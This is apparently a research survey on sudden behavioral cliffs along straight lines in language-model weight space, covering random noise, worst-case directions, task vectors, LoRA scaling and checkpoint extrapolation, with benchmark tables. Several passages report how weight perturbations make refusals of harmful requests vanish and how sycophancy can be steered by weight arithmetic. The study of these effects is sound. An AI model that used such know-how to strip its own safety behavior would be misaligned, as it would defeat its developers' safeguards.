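# Sudden behavioral failure along straight lines in language model weight space

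## What a linear path in weight space is and what counts as a cliff

A large language model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets them, but anyone who has the file can change them afterwards. The simplest change is to pick a direction and move all the weights along it step by step. People do this when they merge models, strengthen or weaken a learned skill, or test how much noise a model tolerates. Often the model's behavior changes little at first. Then, over a short further distance, the model starts failing to end its answers, printing formatting symbols meant to be hidden from users, or producing incoherent text.

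This raises the questions of why behavior changes suddenly when the weights change steadily, and whether the point of failure can be predicted. Researchers have measured parts of this separately, but no published study seems to have tracked stopping, formatting symbols and coherence together along one line, so some steps in the explanation are still inferences.

### How a model produces an answer

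A model's weights form one long list, θ. If the model has d weights, θ is a point in d-dimensional space. Many of these experiments use Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for which d is roughly 7 billion.

Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, here 0.3.

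A decoding method then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. After each choice, the network runs again on the text with the new token added, so every token depends on all the earlier ones, including any bad ones.

Generation ends when the model produces a stop token, which is part of its vocabulary. If the model fails to produce this one token at the right place, the answer runs on. Hugging Face's *Generation with LLMs* explains that if the token never appears, the software cuts the text off at a preset maximum length.

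A chat template turns a list of messages into a single sequence for the model, using more special tokens of this kind to mark where each person's turn begins and ends. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, two chat models built from the same Mistral-7B base use different markers, and the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. Without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The model scores these markers at every step, like any other token, so unless the software blocks them, only their low scores keep them out of the middle of an answer.

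### The path and its direction

A linear path is the set of models with weights θ + αδ, where δ is a fixed direction (a list of d numbers, like θ) and the coefficient α sets how far to move along it. Every value of α gives a complete model that one can run and test. The weights change in proportion to α, but the network is nonlinear, so its outputs need not.

Much depends on how δ is chosen, and Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) choose it in three ways in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. First, they draw δ at random, with each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Second, they search for the worst-case δ, the vector of the same length that does the most damage. Third, they use the direction in which fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower dataset, moved the model. The fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights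 are called a task vector.

Any two checkpoints, or saved states, of one training run also define a direction. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the line through two checkpoints to forecast later weights. For example, it forecasts the weights at step 900 by adding three times the difference between the step 300 and step 0 weights to the step 0 weights.

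In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) write the path from a base model θ₀ to its trained version as θ₀ + λ(θ_end − θ₀). Values of λ between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two models, and values above 1 extrapolate past the trained version. Both ends of an interpolation path are working models, so performance that drops in the middle has to recover. Extrapolation and added random noise don't lead to another working model, so there may be no recovery after a drop.

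Many people follow such paths, without calling them that, when they use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few numbers. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns an update ΔW, which is the product BA of two thin matrices, times a constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, it trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026) scale the finished update and run the model with W₀ + λΔW. Setting λ = 0 gives the original model, and λ = 1 applies the adapter at full strength. Since the same λ multiplies every adapted matrix, the path is linear, and δ is zero for every weight that LoRA didn't adapt.

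Full strength is not necessarily the best point on this path. Guerra and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions about Portuguese oil-drilling reports, using an adapter trained on raw reports. Reducing the adapter to a fraction of its full strength raised the score, which measures similarity to reference answers, from 68.8% to 71.9%.

Two details can cause mistakes when repeating such a sweep. First, LoRA has its own setting called alpha, and the constant in front of BA is that alpha divided by the rank. *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering* (2026) varies this setting after training with A and B fixed, which also gives a linear path, but its alpha is not the α used here. Second, scaling both thin matrices is different from scaling their product, since doubling both A and B multiplies the update by four. Guerra and colleagues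 also merge two adapters by weighting their thin matrices with √λ and √(1−λ). Multiplying these out leaves cross terms between the adapters, so the merged model follows a curve as λ varies.

### Cliff, onset and width

A cliff is a change in some measure of behavior over a short range of α, after a longer range with little change. Its onset, α*, is the value of α at which the measure first falls by a stated amount. Its transition width is the range of α over which the measure falls from 90% to 10% of its starting value.

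Take an invented score table:

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 80 | 80 | 79 | 77 | 30 | 2 |

The starting value is 80, so the two levels are 72 and 8. Linear interpolation between the points gives a score of 72 near α = 3.1 and 8 near α = 4.8. With the onset defined as a 10% fall, α* is 3.1 and the width is 1.7. A steady decline from 80 to 0 over the same range would have a width of 4 and an onset of 0.5.

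The measurements are too coarse to justify these decimals, though. With one measurement per unit of α, the score could cross 72 anywhere between 3 and 4, and 8 anywhere between 4 and 5, so the true width is between almost nothing and 2. The onset also depends on how it is defined. If a loss of one point counts, the same table gives α* = 2. On some tests, the score never gets near 10% of its starting value. For example, a broken model that guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options still gets about 25%, so it makes sense to measure the score above chance on such tests.

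Real curves are less tidy. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, its score on a programming test started at 0.88, was still 0.80 at α = 0.003, fell to 0.45 at 0.005 and reached zero at 0.006. By the definitions above, the onset is about 0.0031 and the width about 0.0025. This counts as a cliff, but the drop is nearly as wide as the plateau before it.

Researchers have also measured failure points for changes to a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it runs. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) measures the dose, or size of the change, applied through a single neuron at which the generated text collapses into repetition. It judges collapse by the share of distinct pairs of neighboring tokens. When the doses were rescaled by each model's average collapse point, the curves from six architectures fell onto one "near-vertical cliff".

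Neural network researchers often call such drops phase transitions, but they use the term loosely. In physics, a phase transition is strictly sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system, and a finite system changes steeply but smoothly. For a cliff to be a phase transition in this sense, its width would have to shrink toward zero as models grow, which a steep curve from a single model cannot show.

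### Loss, probability and score

Whether a change looks sudden also depends on what one plots. One option is the training loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Others are the token probabilities themselves and the scored behavior, such as whether the program ran, whether the answer was right, or whether the output ended.

We can distinguish these with the toy vocabulary from before. Suppose "all" is the correct next word, and moving along some path lowers its logit without changing the other three.

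| Fall in the logit of "all" | Loss | Probability of "all" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.44 | all |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.39 | all |
| 0.4 | 1.06 | 0.35 | the |

The loss and the probability drift. The greedy choice does nothing and then flips.

Chen and colleagues see the same contrast at full scale. The likelihood a model gives to predetermined answers changes smoothly along a random direction. When they instead let the model write its own answers and mark them right or wrong, accuracy stays flat and then drops. Earlier work had found a gradual decline, and they attribute the disagreement mainly to this choice of measure.

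Both the loss and the score can change either abruptly or gradually. Along a bad enough direction, the loss rises sharply over a short distance. A score averaged over many questions can fall gradually if the model starts failing different questions at different values of α. So anyone reporting a cliff has to name the measure, and a smooth loss curve doesn't prove that behavior is safe.

### Why coefficients from different papers do not compare

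The unit of α depends entirely on the scale of δ. In *OPDArena*, α = 0.5 is halfway to the trained model. In Chen and colleagues' random-noise experiments, it would mean adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every weight, more than eighty times the amount that brought the programming score to zero.

Length gives a partial way to compare noise of a given standard deviation σ with the distance between two models. If each of d weights receives independent noise, the squared length of the change is the sum of d squares, each σ² on average, so the length is about σ√d. For σ = 0.003 and 7 billion weights, the length is 251 and varies by only about 0.002 between draws. Chen and colleagues report 250.99, along with the distances between Qwen2.5-7B and several related models. The last column below gives 251 divided by each distance.

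| Move away from Qwen2.5-7B | Length at coefficient 1 | Coefficient that gives length 251 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers (learning rate 0.00001) | 3.14 | 80 |
| To its base model, before chat training | 25.98 | 9.7 |
| To its long-context version | 152.06 | 1.7 |
| To the separate mathematics model | 1,820.83 | 0.14 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 1 per weight | about 83,700 | 0.003 |

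Even noise that sounds tiny can be 80 times as long as the Alpaca task vector. So a report that a model still works at three times the task vector means little without the vector's length. Length is also an imperfect measure, because doubling the weights that produce an attention layer's values and halving the weights that read them leaves the output unchanged but changes the effect of a step of the same length.

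Activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to shift its behavior, uses other units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that researchers usually report steering coefficients in raw units, although activation vectors get longer as models get larger. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead expresses strength as a fraction of the current activation's length, from 0 to 1. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) keeps a separate coefficient and also reports the length of the added vector relative to the average activation at that layer.

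Steering overlaps mathematically with weight changes. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers fine-tuning, LoRA and steering with a single formula, because adding a vector to a linear layer's output is the same as shifting that layer's bias, which is one of the weights. The formula allows the shapes of the curves to be compared, but it does not put the multipliers on a common scale.

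Two moves of equal length in the same model can have very different effects, because one may be in a direction that hardly changes the model's behavior. To isolate the effect of direction, Chen and colleagues rescale their random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions to the same length before comparing them.

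## Random and worst-case directions: flat basins and steep drops

A model can keep working after its weights move far in one direction, yet fail after they move a very short distance in another. Chen and colleagues measured both extremes on the same models, using random directions for the first and worst-case directions for the second.

### Random directions

The experiments tested three chat models of similar size: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-8B-2410. The four benchmarks were MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (grade-school math problems), HumanEval (writing short programs) and AdvBench (harmful requests that a safe model should refuse). Each answer the models wrote scored 1 or 0. Along a random direction, α is the noise level σ.

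On Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stays at exactly 1 up to α = 0.001, and the math and knowledge scores stay at 0.84 and 0.76 up to α = 0.0015. The coding score is less steady. As α rises from 0 to 0.0025 in steps of 0.0005, it is 0.88, 0.89, 0.89, 0.86, 0.86 and 0.83. It falls most steeply between α = 0.005 and 0.0055, from 0.45 to 0.11.

Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin. All three models have basins, but their widths depend on the task. In Qwen and Llama, the safety basin is about as wide as the knowledge basin, and the coding basin is narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin is much narrower than the knowledge basin. So a model doesn't have a single onset, even along one direction. Similarly, in three models that also process images, reading text in images survived more noise than reasoning about charts did.

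Scores can stay flat even when the noise is strong enough to change the output tokens. Qwen2.5-7B was asked for help with hacking a government database, using greedy decoding and nine different draws of noise. Its wording changed from draw to draw, but it refused every time.

Each published curve follows only one random direction. To test whether other directions behave the same way, the researchers sampled random directions and counted how many left the AdvBench score at its best value. They used the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard statistical method, to turn this count into a lower limit on the share of all possible directions that do so. With 99% confidence, more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at σ = 0.01. At σ = 0.02, the lower limit is 65%.

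These noise levels are hard to reconcile with the raw scores. The safety plateau in the raw data ends at 0.001, a tenth of the 0.01 reported for the test. The coding score is zero at 0.006, and it would be odd for a model that can't solve a single programming problem at that level to write fluent, sensible refusals at 0.01. The paper also describes the test as covering values only up to 0.003. Perhaps some of the labels use different units. The test is decent evidence that random directions resemble one another, but I wouldn't conclude from it that safety holds up to 0.01.

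### Worst-case directions

Chen and colleagues found their worst-case δ step by step, following the gradient of the loss upward and rescaling δ after each step.

On all three models, every score was already at its worst at the smallest step tested, and the curves for the four benchmarks lie exactly on top of each other. That step is therefore only an upper limit on where the drop begins in the worst-case direction. There could be a short plateau before the drop, and the drop's width is also unknown.

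### Why both can be true

The number of dimensions explains this. Suppose a model breaks when its weights move a distance r along a particular direction u. A worst-case δ points along u. With 7 billion weights, its length is about 83,700, so the model breaks at α ≈ r/83,700.

A random δ is just as long, but it spreads that length over 7 billion dimensions. Its component along u is a single draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so at the same α it moves the model roughly 1/83,700 as far along u. At α = 0.003, the move has length 251, but its component along u is only about 0.003.

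Even if there are many bad directions, a random δ has only a small component along them. The part of δ that lies in a k-dimensional space has a length of about √k. For a million bad directions, that length is about 1,000, still 84 times shorter than the worst-case vector.

The same averaging explains why random directions give such similar curves. The effect of a random step combines a huge number of small contributions, and the total hardly varies between draws. For the same reason, random sampling will practically never find the worst directions, however many samples one takes. Chen and colleagues compare this to adversarial examples, where a tiny, carefully chosen change to an image fools a classifier. Fine-tuning directions fall between random and worst-case directions.

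This argument explains why random noise does so little harm at first, but not why the plateau ends suddenly, since averaging many small effects could just as well produce a slow decline.

### The earlier safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already described a basin, but only for safety. They perturbed the weights of four chat models and sent each version the first 80 harmful requests from AdvBench. Near the original weights, the models kept refusing. Further out, refusals disappeared in a "sharp, step-like drop". Capability was highest at the original weights and declined gradually away from them, without a plateau.

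The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Peng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-8B |
| Unit of α | Length of the change relative to each layer's weights | Standard deviation of the noise on each weight |
| Largest α reported | 0.5 | 0.007 in the raw scores |
| Safety measure | Refusal phrases in written answers | Written answers judged safe or unsafe |
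| Capability measure | Likelihood of given answers, according to Chen and colleagues | Written answers judged right or wrong |
| Capability result | Gradual decline | Plateau, then collapse |

Chen and colleagues blame the capability measure. This fits the earlier results well, since Peng and colleagues' safety curve is both the one with a plateau and the one they scored from written answers.

Still, the difference in units could also matter. If one layer's weights have a typical size of 0.02 and another's are around 1, Peng and colleagues' scaling with α = 0.1 adds noise of about 0.002 to the first and 0.1 to the second. Chen and colleagues add noise of the same size to both. The two kinds of random direction therefore stress different parts of the network. Separating the explanations would require running both measures with both scalings on one model.

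The safety drop is also hard to measure, because detecting refusals by keyword can go wrong in both directions. The Llama-2 base model, which has no safety training, appeared to refuse some requests because it repeated the system prompt, and the detector picked up phrases in it. Incoherent text would normally contain no refusal phrase and so count as compliance. But Peng and colleagues report that the models still wrote fluent text where refusals had vanished, so at least part of the safety drop comes before the general breakdown.

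The sharpness of the drop is also uncertain. They evaluated 20 steps per axis. If these ran from −0.5 to 0.5, the range they used for their summary safety score, each step was about 0.05, and a drop that looks instantaneous could be spread over a full step.

### Random changes that improve a model

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) found that small random changes often improve performance on single tasks, so random directions do not always leave scores unchanged. They made 500 noisy copies of each Qwen2.5 chat model they tested, using noise with σ = 0.001, and counted the copies that matched or beat the original.

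| Model size | GSM8K | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0% | 8% |
| 32 billion parameters | 64% | 60% |

Countdown is a game in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target.

For the large model, the 60% share of copies that matched or beat the original is not far from what a flat basin would produce. If the noise had no effect and scores differed only by chance, about half of the copies would still match or beat the original. Chance affected the scores because Gan and Isola sampled answers at a temperature of 1 in their main landscape measurements.

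They have stronger evidence that some copies really do outperform the original. They picked the best copies using 200 training examples, then tested them on separate questions. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, even the single best copy clearly beat the original. The gains were larger when they combined the answers of the 50 best of 5,000 copies by voting, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%.

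Part of the improvement is superficial. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, Gan and Isola attribute 19.0 percentage points of the gain from voting to questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and the other 12.3 to questions it had got wrong.

I think most of this is compatible with basins. Chen and colleagues found constant scores on tasks where the model already did well, and a safety score of 1 can't rise. The largest gains are on tasks where the model started low, sometimes because of easily fixed problems such as formatting. Copies that improved on one task also tended to get worse on others, so average performance over many tasks can stay flat while scores on individual tasks change. Both studies tested GSM8K, but a constant score along one direction is little evidence of the spread across 500 directions.

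What the voting gains show about weight space is more doubtful. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained most of them without changing any weights. These are their results for OLMo-3-7B, an open model, on Countdown:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, one greedy answer | 66.6% |
| Vote among 50 selected noisy copies | 91.7% |
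| Vote among random samples from the original model | 92.1% |
| Vote among 50 selected versions with random biases added to the logits | 90.7% |

On this task, varied answers and a vote are enough to produce the gains. Selection matters more for weaker models, whose random samples are often too unreliable to vote on. The voting gains don't require useful specialists near the model's weights, though Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that such specialists exist.

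In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* (2026), Lžičař examined whether a search can find the good copies efficiently, testing Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of Countdown problems. Searching only a few fixed directions beat the ordinary random search on two sets and lost on the other two. The outcome depended on the method for selecting copies before the test. Choosing them with knowledge of the test answers gave better results, but nobody can do that in practice. So even if improved copies are common, it may be hard to tell which ones they are.

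Dufour and colleagues also used a linear approximation to predict how noise in the weights would change the logits, then checked how many of the actual changes in the top-ranked token the approximation reproduced.

| Noise σ | Token changes reproduced |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

At low noise, the network responds almost in proportion to the change in its weights. This proportionality no longer holds by σ = 0.006, where Qwen2.5-7B's coding score reaches zero. The two effects may be related, since they appear at similar noise levels, but they were measured on different models and different tasks. The proportionality also breaks down gradually, so its loss alone wouldn't explain a sudden drop.

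### Larger models tolerate more noise

Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, has no real plateau, but the 7-billion model has a clear one, and the basin of the 32-billion model is nearly twice as wide. Peng and colleagues also found a wider safety basin in a larger model. Gan and Isola's largest model tolerated noise better than their smallest. Noise that hurt every copy of the smallest model on GSM8K left most copies of the largest at least as good as before.

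The gap is even bigger when measured by distance, because the length of a move also grows with the number of weights. Doubling the noise and going from 7 billion to 32 billion weights makes the move about four times as long.

But size isn't the only thing that matters. Chen and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters. At σ = 0.01, its loss had risen only from 3.05 to 3.13, although much less noise had wiped out Qwen2.5-7B's coding score. This doesn't show that the small model is sturdier, because loss on ordinary text is a more forgiving measure than a programming test. But a noise level that is safe for one model family and measure may not be safe for another.

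### Does longer training widen the basin?

In the same small model, Chen and colleagues found that the basin gradually widened during pre-training. They suggest that training past the usual stopping point might make models more robust.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found nearly the opposite. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, added random noise to the weights, and measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on ordinary web text. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. With enough noise, this increase eventually outweighed the benefit of longer training, and models trained on more data had higher perplexity than those trained on less.

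Measuring damage by perplexity instead of loss doesn't explain the disagreement. Longer training lowers the starting perplexity, so a fixed increase in loss would produce a smaller increase in perplexity. Springer and colleagues saw a larger increase in perplexity, so the increase in loss grew too.

The amount of training may explain it. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. Chen and colleagues used eight times that. Dividing tokens by parameters puts the experiments on one scale:

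| Experiment | Tokens per parameter | Effect of more pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 127 million parameters, noise | Up to about 160 | Basin widens |
| Springer and colleagues, 30 million parameters, noise | About 130 to 4,300 | Sensitivity grows |
| Springer and colleagues, OLMo-1B, fine-tuning | Beyond about 2,500 | Scores after fine-tuning fall |
| Springer and colleagues, OLMo-7B, fine-tuning | Up to about 430 | No such fall |

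The first experiment ends roughly where the second begins. Basins could widen early in training and shrink later, in which case both findings would be right. The OLMo results are consistent with this, although they concern fine-tuning and come from models of different sizes.

Chen and colleagues compared checkpoints from a single run, and the learning rate normally falls during a run. Their later checkpoints may therefore be more robust partly because the learning rate was lower, not because the model had seen more text. Springer and colleagues avoided this problem in their noise experiments by training a separate model for each amount of data and lowering the learning rate to zero every time.

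Their evidence is therefore stronger on the narrower question of what happens far beyond the usual amount of training. But both noise experiments measured how well tiny models predict text. Neither tested whether longer training moves the point at which a full-size chat model's written answers fail.

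## Directions made by training: task vectors, checkpoint lines and extrapolation

Few people have a practical reason to move a model's weights along a random or worst-case direction. They use directions that come from training, such as task vectors and lines through checkpoints, to change what the model does. A sudden change in behavior along such a line can therefore mark where a new behavior appears, as well as where an old one breaks.

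### Adding, scaling and negating task vectors

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2022) introduced arithmetic with task vectors. A task vector τ is a model's fine-tuned weights minus its original weights θ₀. A model with weights θ₀ + ατ should have part of the new skill when α is between 0 and 1, an exaggerated version of it when α is above 1, and less of it when α is negative. For example, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on toxic text and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights, which made the original model less toxic. To combine several skills, they added the task vectors and scaled the sum by one coefficient.

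This arithmetic is most reliable for small moves, where a token's logit changes almost in proportion to α. For larger moves, higher-order terms also matter. For example, a logit that changes by 2α + 0.5α² rises by 2.5 at α = 1 but falls by 1.5 at α = −1, so subtracting a task vector doesn't exactly reverse adding it. At α = 4 the logit rises by 16, and the squared term supplies half of that, compared with a fifth at α = 1. Large coefficients can therefore bring out effects that the fine-tuned model barely shows.

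A task vector also contains side effects of the training data, such as its typical style and answer length. Fierro and Roger try to cancel these side effects with contrastive weight steering (*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, 2025). They fine-tune the same model twice, once toward a behavior such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and once toward its opposite, then subtract the second task vector from the first. The starting weights cancel, leaving δ = θ₊ − θ₋, the difference between the two fine-tuned models. If both datasets have the same style, most of its effect on the weights should cancel too.

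Fierro and Roger found that steering with a contrastive weight vector often changed behavior on unfamiliar prompts more than activation steering could before general abilities suffered, though weight steering eventually harms those abilities too. Removing side effects from the vector does not make the network respond to it linearly, so a high enough coefficient can still break the model.

### Past the instruction-tuned model

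Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, report some of the most detailed numbers on what happens as the coefficient grows. They start from the pre-trained weights of Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, and add λ times the difference between the instruction-tuned and pre-trained weights.

These are some of their scores, in percent. IFEval tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, such as a minimum number of words. The MATH problems come from the hardest level of a set of competition problems, BBH is a collection of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro has exam questions with ten options each.

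| λ | IFEval | MATH | BBH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-trained) | 19.4 | 16.3 | 54.3 | 42.4 |
| 0.5 | 46.4 | 43.3 | 61.7 | 44.0 |
| 0.9 | 75.1 | 55.9 | 62.5 | 41.4 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 77.1 | 55.8 | 63.3 | 39.8 |
| 1.2 | 71.4 | 52.8 | 61.7 | 36.7 |
| 1.4 | 64.5 | 42.2 | 59.0 | 32.5 |
| 1.6 | 50.5 | 21.4 | 53.7 | 26.0 |
| 1.8 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| 2.0 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 31.7 | 11.6 |

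Hu and colleagues call this a "performance cliff", but the term only really fits MATH. The MATH score falls to 90% of its λ = 1 value near λ = 1.25 and to 10% near λ = 1.76, a width of 0.51. It stays above 90% from about λ = 0.75 to 1.25, so the fall is about as wide as the plateau. The IFEval score starts to drop at almost the same point but is still at 13% of its λ = 1 value at λ = 2. MMLU-Pro has no plateau. Its score peaks before the halfway point between the two models, then declines to roughly the level of guessing at λ = 2.

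Accuracy on MATH may collapse first because a long derivation fails if any step fails, while a multiple-choice question requires only one choice. Difficulty could also matter, since the MATH problems are the hardest in the set.

The calibration figures suggest that the model's accuracy can collapse without its answer probabilities becoming nearly uniform. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is in its answers and how often it is right. On MMLU-Pro, the error rises from 0.53 at λ = 1 to 0.67 at λ = 2. If the gap is all overconfidence, adding it to the accuracy gives the average confidence, which falls only from about 93% to 79%. The model at λ = 2 would then still strongly prefer one of the ten options, though its choice is hardly better than a guess.

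### Between the pre-trained and instruction-tuned models

Gemma-3-12B changes gradually between λ = 0 and λ = 1. Its IFEval and MATH scores rise, and its MMLU-Pro score is higher in the middle (44.2% at λ = 0.4) than at either end.

*Task Vector Descent* (2026) also finds that accuracy on GSM8K varies smoothly along the lines from SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model, to checkpoints from fine-tuning on math problems, even for the longer runs. But on the line from the Qwen2.5 base model to Qwen2.5-Coder, which had far more additional training, on code, the points in between score worse than both ends. This happens at all three sizes tested, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and on both coding and other tasks. The amount of training that separates two models seems to matter, as it does for loss barriers in general.

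Hu and colleagues' data also contain much more abrupt changes. Moving Qwen2.5-7B's weights a tenth of the way back toward its pre-trained version lowers its score from 82.8 to 58.1 on ToxiGen, a test for toxic output on which higher scores are safer. The pre-trained model scores 60.3, so practically the whole safety gain disappears in that first step. Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score falls from 73.0% to 39.2% over the first tenth of its path back.

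If these drops are real, they are among the steepest along any training direction. But they could also come from a difference in test conditions, such as using a chat template for the finished instruction-tuned models but not for the mixtures.

Another irregularity makes this more plausible. Hu and colleagues mixed the same models in two ways, along a straight line and along an arc (spherical interpolation). For models that are close together, the arc almost coincides with the line. The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B at λ = 0.6 do score almost the same on most tests:

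| Path at λ = 0.6 | BBH | MMLU-Pro | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 55.3 | 45.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Arc | 55.1 | 45.5 | 30.0 | 53.4 |

The IFEval scores along the straight line also zigzag, from 43.3% at λ = 0.3 to 27.0%, 50.1% and 32.7% at the next three points, while those along the arc rise steadily. A single sudden drop wouldn't produce this pattern. Some setting that affects written answers, such as the prompt format or the stopping rule, probably differed between runs. When a sudden drop appears between two merged models, the first thing to check is whether both ran with the same template and stop tokens.

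### Extrapolating reinforcement learning checkpoints

Extrapolation can also save training time. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* reports that most weights move along nearly straight lines during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model practices on problems whose answers a program can check. In the main run, a straight line accounted for 85% of the median weight's variation over time, compared with 43% in an ordinary fine-tuning run.

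This makes it possible to guess later weights from two earlier checkpoints, at steps t₀ and t₁:

W(t′) = W(t₀) + β(W(t₁) − W(t₀)), where β = (t′ − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀).

On AIME24, a set of competition math problems, the extrapolated model's score rises and then falls as the target step t′ increases. With checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, the score peaks near step 900 (β = 3). The paper's explanation is that 300 steps give an imperfect estimate of each weight's slope, and that extrapolation multiplies the error.

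The actual training run supports part of this. The normally trained model scored 34.9% on AIME24 after 800 steps and 38.3% after 1,200, so it was still improving when the extrapolated model had passed its peak. If the extrapolated weights had matched the real ones, they would have improved too, so they must have left the real training path in a way that hurt performance.

But where extrapolation fails depends on the absolute size of the error, and so on the distance covered as well as on β. In another experiment, the researchers alternated 20 steps of real training with an extrapolation over the next 100. Each cycle covers 120 steps using a slope from 20, so β is 6, twice the value at the peak. Yet this schedule passed 38% after 180 real training steps, while ordinary training needed about 1,100. A slope from 20 steps should be noisier than one from 300, but the model travels only a short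 distance before real training corrects the error.

A systematic error seems more likely to be the main problem than random error in the slopes. For example, the real path may bend after step 300 while the extrapolation keeps going straight. The learning rate was 0.000001, and AdamW typically moves a weight by no more than about that much per step. Over 300 steps, each weight would move by at most about 0.0003, or 0.0009 after tripling. Even if all of this movement were random error, it would be weaker than noise with σ = 0.001, which left Qwen2.5-7B's scores nearly unchanged. The model here has only 1.5 billion parameters and probably tolerates less noise, so random error could still do some harm.

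Extrapolation can also fail without an estimation error of this kind. Hu and colleagues use the exact difference between two finished models as their direction, and performance still collapses when they follow it too far. This isn't quite the same test, because no later Gemma checkpoint exists to show where further training would have led.

A better test would fit each weight's slope to many checkpoints between steps 0 and 300 instead of two. The peak should move well beyond step 900 if random error causes the decline, but should hardly move if the cause is a bend in the path.

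Straight-line movement doesn't guarantee good performance. With a tenfold higher learning rate, the weights still moved in nearly straight lines, but the AIME24 score dropped from 42% to 32%.

### From direct answers to visible reasoning

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, found a much sharper change when they interpolated between two working models, the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B. The Instruct version (λ = 0) answers directly. The Thinking version (λ = 1) writes out its reasoning, closes it with a special token, and then answers. Wu and colleagues counted the answers that contained this closing token.

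The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks, along with the average answer length and the share of answers with the marker on IFEval. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| λ | AIME 2025 | GPQA | IFEval | IFEval length in tokens | IFEval answers with marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6% | 41.3% | 83.5% | 1,174 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 48.9% | 79.7% | 4,933 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 61.3% | 70.2% | 6,492 | 1.6% |
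| 0.5 | 62.5% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 2,932 | 69.9% |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 66.2% | 85.9% | 1,445 | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 66.2% | 86.9% | 1,556 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 80.4% | 65.8% | 86.6% | 2,091 | 100% |

Wu and colleagues divide the path into three stages. Below λ = 0.4, answers to many questions get longer, but the marker is almost absent. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the marker appears and accuracy on AIME rises quickly. Above 0.6, the average AIME answer grows from 12,681 tokens at λ = 0.6 to 22,813 at λ = 1, with little further gain in accuracy.

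The marker's appearance is a cliff by the definition used here. Moving back from the Thinking model, the share stays near 100% for 0.4 of the path. It then falls from 90% to 10% over about 0.16, estimated by linear interpolation between measurements. The measurements are 0.1 apart, so the true width of this fall could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.2.

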